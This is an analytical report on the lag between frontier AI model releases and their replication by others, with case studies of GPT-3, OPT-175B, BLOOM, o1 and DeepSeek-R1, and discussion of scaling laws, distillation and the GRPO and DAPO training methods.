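# How fast published methods let others replicate frontier AI models

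## What does it take to replicate a frontier model, and how is the speed measured?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies disclose very different amounts about the frontier models they train. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, it published a detailed paper on how it had trained the model but did not make the model available to download. Other developers then set out to rebuild it. Replicating a model means training a new one from scratch that has the same design and performance. Matching a model only requires reaching its performance, with any design and by any method.

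The lag is the time between a model's announcement and another developer replicating or matching it. It matters for judging how long a developer keeps its lead after publishing, or how many others will soon have the same capability. It is easy to misread because a follower may catch up by using the paper, adding computing power, building on models that others have released, or hiring the leader's former employees.

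### Making a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without training it. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the network goes through an enormous body of text, predicting the next word or word fragment at each step. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. GPT-3 was essentially a product of pre-training alone. Developers now add further stages, in which they train the model on examples of the answers they want, then have it produce its own answers and reinforce those that score well. Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its model o1, is reinforcement learning in which the model writes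 out its working before answering and receives a reward if a check shows the answer is correct.

Replicating a frontier model takes compute, data, methods and skilled people. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute is the largest expense. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Its competitor Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for research and development and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year.

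Data used to be cheap compared with compute, but it no longer is. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimated that GPT-3's raw training text cost about $660,000, while a typical project to build a similar model spent about thirty times as much on compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data, including the practice environments used for reinforcement learning.

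Methods cover the design of the network, the mixture of the data, many settings (hyperparameters) such as how fast the weights change, and the tricks that keep thousands of chips busy. A finished method is information, so it costs nothing to copy, but finding it is expensive. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and the final training runs of its released models took roughly a tenth of that (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

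If followers can learn from the leader what works, they should be able to skip part of this search and spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the accounts of two followers. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the budget at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Excluding the training of MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12 percent, which is a lower bound because the research behind those models stays in the total. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

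Of the inputs needed to replicate a model, expertise is the hardest to get from a paper. Cottier estimated that the core team for a model like GPT-3 needs at least two years of combined experience training networks of that size, including experience diagnosing problems in large training runs.

### What a developer can release

Developers can release the parts of a model separately, and each part saves different work for teams trying to replicate the model, though developers often describe a model as just "open" or "closed".

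| What the developer releases | What it spares a follower | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | Part of the search for a method that works | Compute, data, code, engineers, and a search for whatever the description omits |
| Training code | Writing and debugging much of the software | Compute, data, and adaptation to other hardware |
| Training data | Collecting, filtering and deduplicating text | Compute, code and engineers |
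| Weights | Training altogether | Hardware to run the model |
| Paid access | Building a model, for those who only want to use one | Everything, for those who want their own |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Releasing the weights gives other developers the model's capability the same day, while a paper only shortens their list of things to try, and they must still pay for a training run. But the weights do not reveal the data or the training procedure, so downloading a model does not show a developer how to make the next one.

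Cottier tried to quantify how much it helps to release hyperparameters, training code or datasets. He estimated that fully disclosing the hyperparameters saves about 8 percent of the compute cost of replicating a GPT-3-like model, with a 90 percent interval from 1 to 20 percent. He also compared two groups that tried to rebuild GPT-3. The lack of public code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, by about two months, and Meta by about two weeks, because Meta had more engineers and could write its own. The lack of ready datasets delayed EleutherAI by perhaps another four weeks. These are one researcher's best guesses, with wide intervals, but the effects are small compared with the nearly two years that replication took. Cottier attributes that lag to the followers' limited compute and expertise.

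### The routes by which capability spreads

Cottier uses the word diffusion for the movement of models, code, data and ideas from one developer to another. He distinguishes four mechanisms:

- open publication, in which the original developer makes the thing public or permits someone else to;
- replication, in which another developer trains a model from random weights with an identical architecture and comes within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests);
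- incremental research, in which a developer makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result;
- multiple discovery, in which two developers arrive at the same idea independently.

Cottier concedes that the 2 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The rarity of strict replication matters more. He found that incremental research produced nine models of GPT-3's general kind before any deliberate replication succeeded, so counting only replications would miss most of the spread. Multiple discovery belongs on the list because it bears on what would have happened if nobody had published, although it is not really a form of spread.

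Cottier set leaks and espionage aside because they did not seem to have played a part so far, although the introduction to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists theft and leaked information among the possible routes. Staff movement deserves more attention. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip among researchers and moves between employers, alongside public information, as ways a leader's methods reach others. Outsiders can hardly measure how much spreads this way, and even the companies involved struggle to prove it. In June 2026 a US federal judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. The judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*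 (2026). The ruling does not establish how much knowledge engineers take with them when they change employers.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has grown most in importance since Cottier wrote. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term once had a narrower sense, in which the weaker model learned to match the stronger one's probabilities, which a paying customer usually cannot see in full. A follower who distils needs access to the stronger model but not its paper or weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

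Sources disagree about how much distillation speeds up a follower. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy and significantly shortens their development times. Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation only starts a long process, most of which the follower must carry out itself, and that its share of the final performance is shrinking as reinforcement learning grows. Anthropic and the agencies have an interest in the larger estimate, though they have also seen account records that Lambert has not. Whatever the size of the speedup, distillation complicates the measurement of lags, because a follower who used it caught up partly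 by means unrelated to publication.

### Three clocks

The lag can be measured until somebody builds a better model, until a model at least as good has open weights, or until a deliberate replication succeeds. Cottier's dates for GPT-3 show why one has to specify which. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta completed a deliberate replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months. OPT-175B was also the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could obtain, so the last two lags were the same for GPT-3, but only by coincidence.

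The three clocks measure different things. The better-model clock depends on the strongest rivals, who may need little from the paper. The open-weights clock depends on whether someone who can build the model is willing to release the weights. The replication clock depends on whether anyone wants a copy. Most developers who could make one would rather build something new, so a long replication lag is weak evidence that replication was difficult.

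The measured lag also depends on which events mark its start and end. DeepMind had produced Gopher seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but it published its own paper only in December 2021, so an outsider relying on publications would have counted 19 months. The lag until an open model depends on what counts as open. OPT-175B was available to researchers on request. If a model is open only when anyone can download it, the lag had probably not ended by November 2022, when Cottier was 90 percent confident that no such model was clearly better than GPT-3. The starting point is also debatable. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner than it did, and a lag measured from publication leaves those months out.

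Most current figures measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Both figures measure how long it took someone to match a level of performance, by any combination of methods.

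### Algorithmic progress and compute-equivalent gain

A lag in months also reflects both better methods and bigger budgets. To separate the two, researchers measure algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, due to better methods or data. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because "algorithmic" is a little misleading for a measure that includes data.

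The corresponding measure for a single improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for techniques that developers apply after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the calculation works for any method. If the new method reaches a given performance with training compute C, and the old method would need an estimated C′ to reach the same performance, the gain is C′/C.

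In a hypothetical example, a model trained by the old method with 100 units of compute answers 60 percent of the questions on a test. A model trained by the new method with the same compute answers 70 percent. The old method would need 400 units to reach 70 percent, so the compute-equivalent gain is 400/100, or 4. If the gain is the same at every scale, a follower who learns the new method can reach the original 60 percent with 25 units instead of 100.

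A scale-dependent method has a compute-equivalent gain that grows with the compute spent. If the gain in the same example were only 2 at 25 units, the follower's 25 units would be equivalent to 50 units without the method, and the model would fall short of 60 percent. Publishing a scale-dependent method therefore helps large developers more than small ones. Epoch AI's leading example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

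Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark, by their measure, does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve a model on all kinds of tasks, while many techniques help only with particular ones.

Algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability, also makes lags harder to interpret. Most published estimates put the reduction at several-fold a year. If it were threefold, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute budget would match the leader's model after two years, even if the leader had published nothing about that model, as long as the developer could still use improvements from the rest of the field.

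### What would have happened without the paper

A paper's contribution is the difference between the lag that occurred and the lag that would have occurred had the developer kept its method secret. We can observe only the first. If followers needed 20 months with the paper, that figure alone doesn't show whether the paper saved them two months or forty.

Followers might have found the method by themselves. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws that led to it, another developer would have discovered one or the other within about six months. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 1 to 18 months, which reflects how little is known about such questions.

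Announcing a model's capabilities can also speed replication, separately from the technical content of a paper, although the two often arrive together. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up followers. In his account, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not been convinced that such a model was worth building. A demonstration without a paper might also have convinced them.

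RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting protein shapes, suggests how closely a team can replicate a model from an announcement and an outline. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built it within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew AlphaFold 2's broad plan but not its exact architecture or training procedure, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold appeared. Without those details, RoseTTAFold still came most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, scoring 80.3 percent on one measure compared with 90.2 percent. The missing details may not explain the whole gap, because Epoch AI estimates that the team also used only about half as much compute.

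Part of any lag also does not depend on what the follower knows. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months.

A fair comparison would need two models that are similarly hard to replicate, one with a published method and one without, and followers with the same compute, staff and motivation to copy each. It would need the dates when the followers started and finished. The announcement would have to come well before the paper, and in the meantime nobody could train on the leader's outputs or use open weights. The comparison would also have to include failed and undisclosed attempts, or the quick successes would skew the average. No real case meets all these conditions. Reasoning training comes closest, because OpenAI announced o1 without describing how it had trained the model, and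 DeepSeek published a method some months later with its own model, R1, so some followers came before the paper and others after it. But DeepSeek released R1's weights along with the paper, and the later followers could use both.

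## How long did it take others to rebuild GPT-3 from its paper?

Meta published the first deliberate replication of GPT-3 about 23 months after OpenAI's paper. By then, several companies had trained comparable or better models of their own design, and a volunteer group had built smaller models similar to GPT-3. All of them had access to most of the method used to build GPT-3.

### What OpenAI disclosed

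*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (weights), is usually called GPT-3. For each model, the paper lists the number and width of the layers, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how much text the model processes per step). It also gives the amount of training text, 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and its sources: about 60 percent filtered web pages, 22 percent a more selective web collection, and the rest books and Wikipedia. It explains how the researchers filtered the web pages.

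Readers could check the paper's compute figure using its parameter and token counts. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the figure in the paper. OpenAI reused the design of GPT-2, its previous model, except for a change to how the layers attend to earlier text.

OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" identifies the two book collections only as Books1 and Books2. It has only about two sentences on how OpenAI had split the model across many chips, which is one of the harder engineering problems at this size.

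OpenAI also delayed publishing the paper, as a senior member of the company told the researcher Toby Shevlane. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that training had ended seven months before the paper appeared.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Date | Who provided the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | trained by December 2020 | DeepMind |
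| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 2.7 billion | under 10²³ | 2021 | free access to Google chips |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | under 10²³ | 2021 | free access to Google chips |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | 0.6 to 0.9 × 10²³ | February 2022 | CoreWeave, a cloud company |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | about 3 × 10²³ | May 2022 | Meta |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | over 10²³ | by July 2022 | French state research agencies |

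### EleutherAI's smaller models

EleutherAI's founding goal was to replicate GPT-3, according to Sid Black, the main contributor to its largest model. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were about the size of two smaller models in OpenAI's paper, which had taken 1.5 and 4 percent as much compute as the full GPT-3. The free Google chips were not enough to train a model that large. CoreWeave then lent the group 96 newer Nvidia chips, partly to test how well its hardware worked for training a large language model.

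Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to choose training settings for GPT-NeoX-20B, because trying out many settings at 20 billion parameters was impractical. They copied the batch size of OpenAI's largest model and picked a learning rate between those published for the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. They concede that these settings were almost certainly not optimal, because they had changed the design and used different training text. The team had other sources too. Stella Biderman told Cottier that they had already trained several smaller models and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

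GPT-NeoX-20B beat a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four. Black and colleagues found that it also outperformed OpenAI's models on arithmetic, and they suspect this is because its training text included equations. Cottier judged it less capable than GPT-3 overall. He estimated that its training used 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, just under a third of GPT-3's compute, although his text says "roughly 3x", evidently a slip. The batch size and number of steps that Black and colleagues report imply even less, about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, or under a fifth of GPT-3's.

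Cottier blames EleutherAI's failure to reach 175 billion parameters on a shortage of chips. Black thought there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only compute. Cottier considered that estimate overconfident but still put the chance above 20 percent. An EleutherAI participant replied that the group stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. If so, the size of GPT-NeoX-20B is weak evidence of what a volunteer group could have built from OpenAI's paper.

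### Meta's replication

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match the sizes and performance of OpenAI's models. OPT-175B has the same number of layers as GPT-3 and the same layer width. Meta largely followed the published settings, but planned a peak learning rate twice as high as OpenAI's, with smaller batches.

The model's prediction error shot up several times during the run, and each time the team had to return to a saved copy and lower the learning rate. It is unclear whether the higher learning rate caused these jumps. Hardware failures also forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. At the top speed Zhang and colleagues report, their 992 chips could have done the arithmetic in 25 days, but Cottier estimates that training took 33. Meta published its logbook of the run along with the code because papers usually leave out such problems.

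Zhang and colleagues found that, without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On three more, both families of models behaved too erratically to compare. With worked examples in the prompt, OPT lagged behind on average, though the gap varied a lot from task to task. Some of the difference may come from how the models were tested. On one reading test, Meta's team could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when it ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. In November 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a project to put many models through the same tests, reported that the field still had no common standard. OPT-175B replicated GPT-3's design and, roughly, its scores, but Zhang and colleagues' results do not establish that it came within the 2 percent that Cottier's definition requires.

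Most of the 23 months had passed before Meta began. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to a trained model, and that another four months went by before publication. That puts the start around October 2021, 16 or 17 months after OpenAI's paper. Meta trained other large models during 2021, and its engineers presumably learned from them. Still, the lag mostly reflects when Meta decided to copy GPT-3 rather than how long the copying took.

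OPT-175B was also far cheaper than GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, he puts total compute at $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. GPT-3's core team had 25 people, and OPT-175B's had 11. Most of the saving on the final run seems to come from Meta's newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. That would account for nearly all of the sevenfold difference.

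### BLOOM

BigScience, an open collaboration started by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with a compute grant worth about €3 million. Anyone could download BLOOM, whereas Meta released OPT-175B only on request. BLOOM is multilingual and was never meant to copy GPT-3. Cottier counts it as similar to GPT-3, though not clearly better.

*BLOOM* (2022) lists among its engineering contributors people who had written Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, the two open software tools that BigScience used to split the model across chips. Their knowledge of these tools may have helped the project make up for its small staff.

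### Rivals who built something else

Cottier's study combines nine detailed case studies with a wider survey. For the survey, he looked for every model published up to September 2022 that resembled GPT-3 in design and used at least 10²³ FLOP. He found 13, including GPT-3. He treats his compute figures as accurate only to within a factor of two.

DeepMind was the fastest to follow, producing Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher beat the best results from earlier models, including GPT-3, on 100 tasks, or 81 percent of those compared. But Gopher used almost twice GPT-3's compute, and Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind was already scaling up language models and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Seven months is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a developer could go from reading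 the paper to a finished model.

Cottier thinks the Gopher paper could have come out nine months sooner. He speculates that DeepMind delayed it for the same reason it withheld the model's weights, which Irving said was to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. He also believes the delays to the GPT-3 and Gopher papers slowed other developers significantly, though he did not estimate by how much.

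Google took longer. Cottier estimates that it needed 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with a model called PaLM. A former Google engineer told him that Google clearly had the resources earlier, but that she was unsure it would have been a priority.

### What held followers back and what helped them

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the second. Every developer that succeeded had between $1 million and $10 million to spend on compute, and he estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90 percent interval 3 to 81). PanGu-α, a Chinese model from Huawei and its partners, was one project that ran short of compute. It had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, and Cottier is 90 percent confident that it was clearly worse than GPT-3.

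Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that a developer with $2 million for compute would have needed talent and hardware found only at the top three to seven laboratories, because that budget left room for almost no mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with a combined two years of relevant experience could have rebuilt GPT-3.

This ranking fits EleutherAI better than Google and DeepMind, which by Cottier's account lacked conviction rather than resources. He ranks publicity first among the things that sped followers up, and most of it came from people using the model. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak for six weeks after the paper came out, then rose sharply in July 2020 when early users of OpenAI's paid service posted examples of GPT-3 writing code. Cottier could not tell whether the paper, this excitement or inside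 knowledge prompted the rival laboratories to act.

He ranks sponsored compute second, based on EleutherAI and BigScience, and open training tools third. Nvidia had released Megatron-LM in 2019, before GPT-3. In April 2021 researchers published a much fuller account of how to combine different ways of splitting a model across thousands of chips, along with software for doing so. It covered much of what OpenAI had left out. Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all built on Megatron-LM, and all but Meta seem to have used Microsoft's DeepSpeed as well. Black told Cottier that the tools were frustrating but he was glad to have them.

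Developers rebuilding GPT-3 always combined its paper with papers, code and datasets from other developers, a process Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. A developer that keeps some details secret can slow this process only until someone else publishes them.

### What one published method was worth

One later paper allows a rough calculation of how much compute a published method can save. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

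L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. The second term is the added loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the added loss from finite data.

With the constants printed in the paper (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), GPT-3's size and data give a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 2.00. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the data term, which means OpenAI trained a very large model on too little text. Compute is roughly 6ND, so reaching a given loss takes the least compute when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Cottier found that about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would match GPT-3's loss with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute OpenAI used.

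The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed, and that rounding had distorted the printed constants further. Repeating Cottier's calculation with the corrected figures roughly halves the saving:

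| Constants used | GPT-3's predicted loss | Cheapest model with equal loss | Compute (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed | 2.00 | 15 billion parameters, 1.17 trillion tokens | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.0 times |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 1.98 | 20 billion parameters, 1.06 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' | 2.01 | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.6 times |

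The last row is the most believable. It implies about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model and that its two other methods recommended. Cottier's 15-billion-parameter model would have 78 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's practical advice still holds after the correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust.

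Even the 1.6 figure is uncertain, because GPT-3 is about ten times larger than the biggest models used to fit the formula and was trained on different text. Two models with equal loss can also score differently on particular tasks.

Cottier argued that after DeepMind's paper a group like EleutherAI seemed able to match GPT-3, because 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP was close to what he thought GPT-NeoX-20B had used. With the corrected constants, EleutherAI would have needed two to three times as much compute as it had. The method also came too late for the first replication, because DeepMind published it in March 2022, about two months after Meta had finished training OPT-175B.

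### How far to trust the six-month estimate

Cottier had little evidence for his guess that, without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have built a model like GPT-3 within about six months. He first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than the field would have expected, using a weighted average of three figures: 25 months from extrapolating the growth of training compute (weighted at 30 percent), 2 months from allowing for the fact that record-setting models are often well ahead of the trend (50 percent), and 12 months from one researcher's offhand remark (20 percent). The average was 11 months, which he cut to six after considering a few comments from people in the field.

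The result depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. The trend lines alone put GPT-3 anywhere from 9 to 75 months early, depending on which models he included. He also used the same six months for a separate estimate of how much GPT-3 accelerated DeepMind and Google. The sequence of events offers a loose check. No other developer announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver did so a year after OpenAI's paper, but DeepMind was already working in that direction before the paper came out. This makes a delay of many years without the papers unlikely, but it isn't enough to tell whether the delay would have been two months or eighteen.

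### Building a model and downloading one

Cottier counts roughly ten developers that built a model like GPT-3 between May 2020 and August 2022. He is 85 percent confident that every publicly known one was either a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or a partnership that included such a company.

Within two years, OpenAI's paper had helped perhaps ten well-funded developers build their own models like GPT-3. Once one of them, Meta, shared the weights of OPT-175B, far more people could use such a model. Cottier estimates that about 1,000 researchers (90 percent interval 200 to 3,000) qualified for access, compared with 73 people in all the core teams he could count. He also estimates that it cost $240 to run BLOOM, a similar model, for a day, long enough to generate 150 million words.

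## How quickly was reasoning training copied, before and after its method was published?

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The first developers to replicate it had no paper to work from, unlike those who replicated GPT-3, who had one from the first day. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek published R1's weights and a report on its training.

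### The first followers of o1

OpenAI said that o1's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm or the data, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks later. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the preview as comparable to OpenAI's on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview the same month, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025. According to *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the Chinese company Moonshot published a paper on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 a few hours later.

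DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives scores of 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for o1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The test has 30 questions, so the difference is less than one question. R1 was also slightly ahead on one programming benchmark, but it was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7 percent) and well behind on short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0 percent). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's publications because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

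These scores are for the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. The lag was only five weeks from that version, but a little over four months from OpenAI's first announcement. Both figures measure the time taken to match o1, not to replicate its design, which nobody outside OpenAI could have knowingly done.

### What the announcement gave away

Epoch AI sees these months as evidence of a "four minute mile" effect, in which once one company achieves something, others know they can do it too and put effort into it. It has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning training about two weeks after o1's announcement. The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert similarly argued in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025) that new training recipes normally don't protect a company's lead, because either a proof of concept motivates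 rivals or the knowledge leaks.

A secondhand account from an unnamed source suggests that secrecy worked better than this. According to that account, OpenAI had the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing it, and its employees wrongly assumed that other companies had found something similar. Rumours and press reports about the project had not been enough for rivals to copy it.

Both readings can be right if rivals only started working seriously once they could see o1's results and use the model. In that case, the secret would have lasted until a few months after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Without knowing when OpenAI finished it, nobody can calculate the lag from discovery to copying.

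DeepSeek had already published R1's central algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. As with DeepMind and Gopher, the time between the leader's announcement and the follower's model therefore understates how long the follower had been working.

DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest some of the work that a paper from OpenAI might have made unnecessary. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, but it found steps hard to define and the grader easy to exploit. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of an answer, as chess programs explore moves. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and DeepSeek could not get the approach to keep improving the model. *DeepSeek-R1* does not report how long these attempts took.

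The academics who built RoseTTAFold, which came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months, also worked from a demonstration and an outline. They knew from the outline that AlphaFold 2 used one trained system to predict a protein's structure from sets of related sequences, and that it used attention, the Transformer's central mechanism. Unlike those trying to replicate o1, they could not run the model they were copying.

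They also needed far less compute than training a language model takes. Epoch AI estimates that they used 64 chips for four weeks, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. So their speed is a poor guide to what followers with little compute can do.

### The method DeepSeek published

The algorithm at the centre of R1 is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

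1. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes several attempts. DeepSeek used 16 per question in one of its runs.
2. A program scores each attempt by a fixed rule. In mathematics, an attempt gets 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests.
3. The program compares each score with the scores of the whole group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

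The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right twice. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. On an easier question, with seven of eight correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of only +0.38, and the single wrong one has −2.65. Rare successes and rare failures therefore change the model most.

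To keep each change small, GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

where ρ is the new probability of the text divided by its old probability. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the model gains nothing by moving further than that in one round. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group average instead and saves the cost of that network.

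DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, its pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The result, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME during training, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base in four stages:

- training on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning
- reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers
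- training the base model again on about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, which it sampled mostly from the model after the previous stage, and 200,000 examples of other tasks
- a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness

The first version of the R1 report did not include the training data, the code or most of the settings. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, which gave many of the settings and the number of questions in each category, including 26,000 in mathematics. According to that version, the reasoning stages took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the pre-training of V3-Base, so Epoch AI calls many claims about R1's low cost overstated. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵.

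### Rebuilding R1 from the report

The quickest attempts to replicate R1 were small. Within days of its release, researchers at Berkeley produced TinyZero, a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to check and revise its working on number puzzles. They put the cost at under $30. TinyZero reproduced the effect DeepSeek had described but not R1's general ability.

*DAPO* (2025) provides a closer test of DeepSeek's R1 report because its team tried to repeat a specific result. DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's pre-trained open-weight model, and reached 47 percent on AIME. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University started from the same model and reached only 30 percent with plain GRPO. *DAPO* concludes from this, and from other groups' similar difficulties, that DeepSeek may have omitted critical details. On 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release,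 the team published a method that reached 50 percent, along with its code and data.

The team made its changes one at a time:

| Change to plain GRPO | AIME 2024 score after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Ignore attempts that the length limit cut off | 36 |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong attempts gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, so that long attempts count for more | 42 |
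| Replace questions that the model gets all right or all wrong | 50 |

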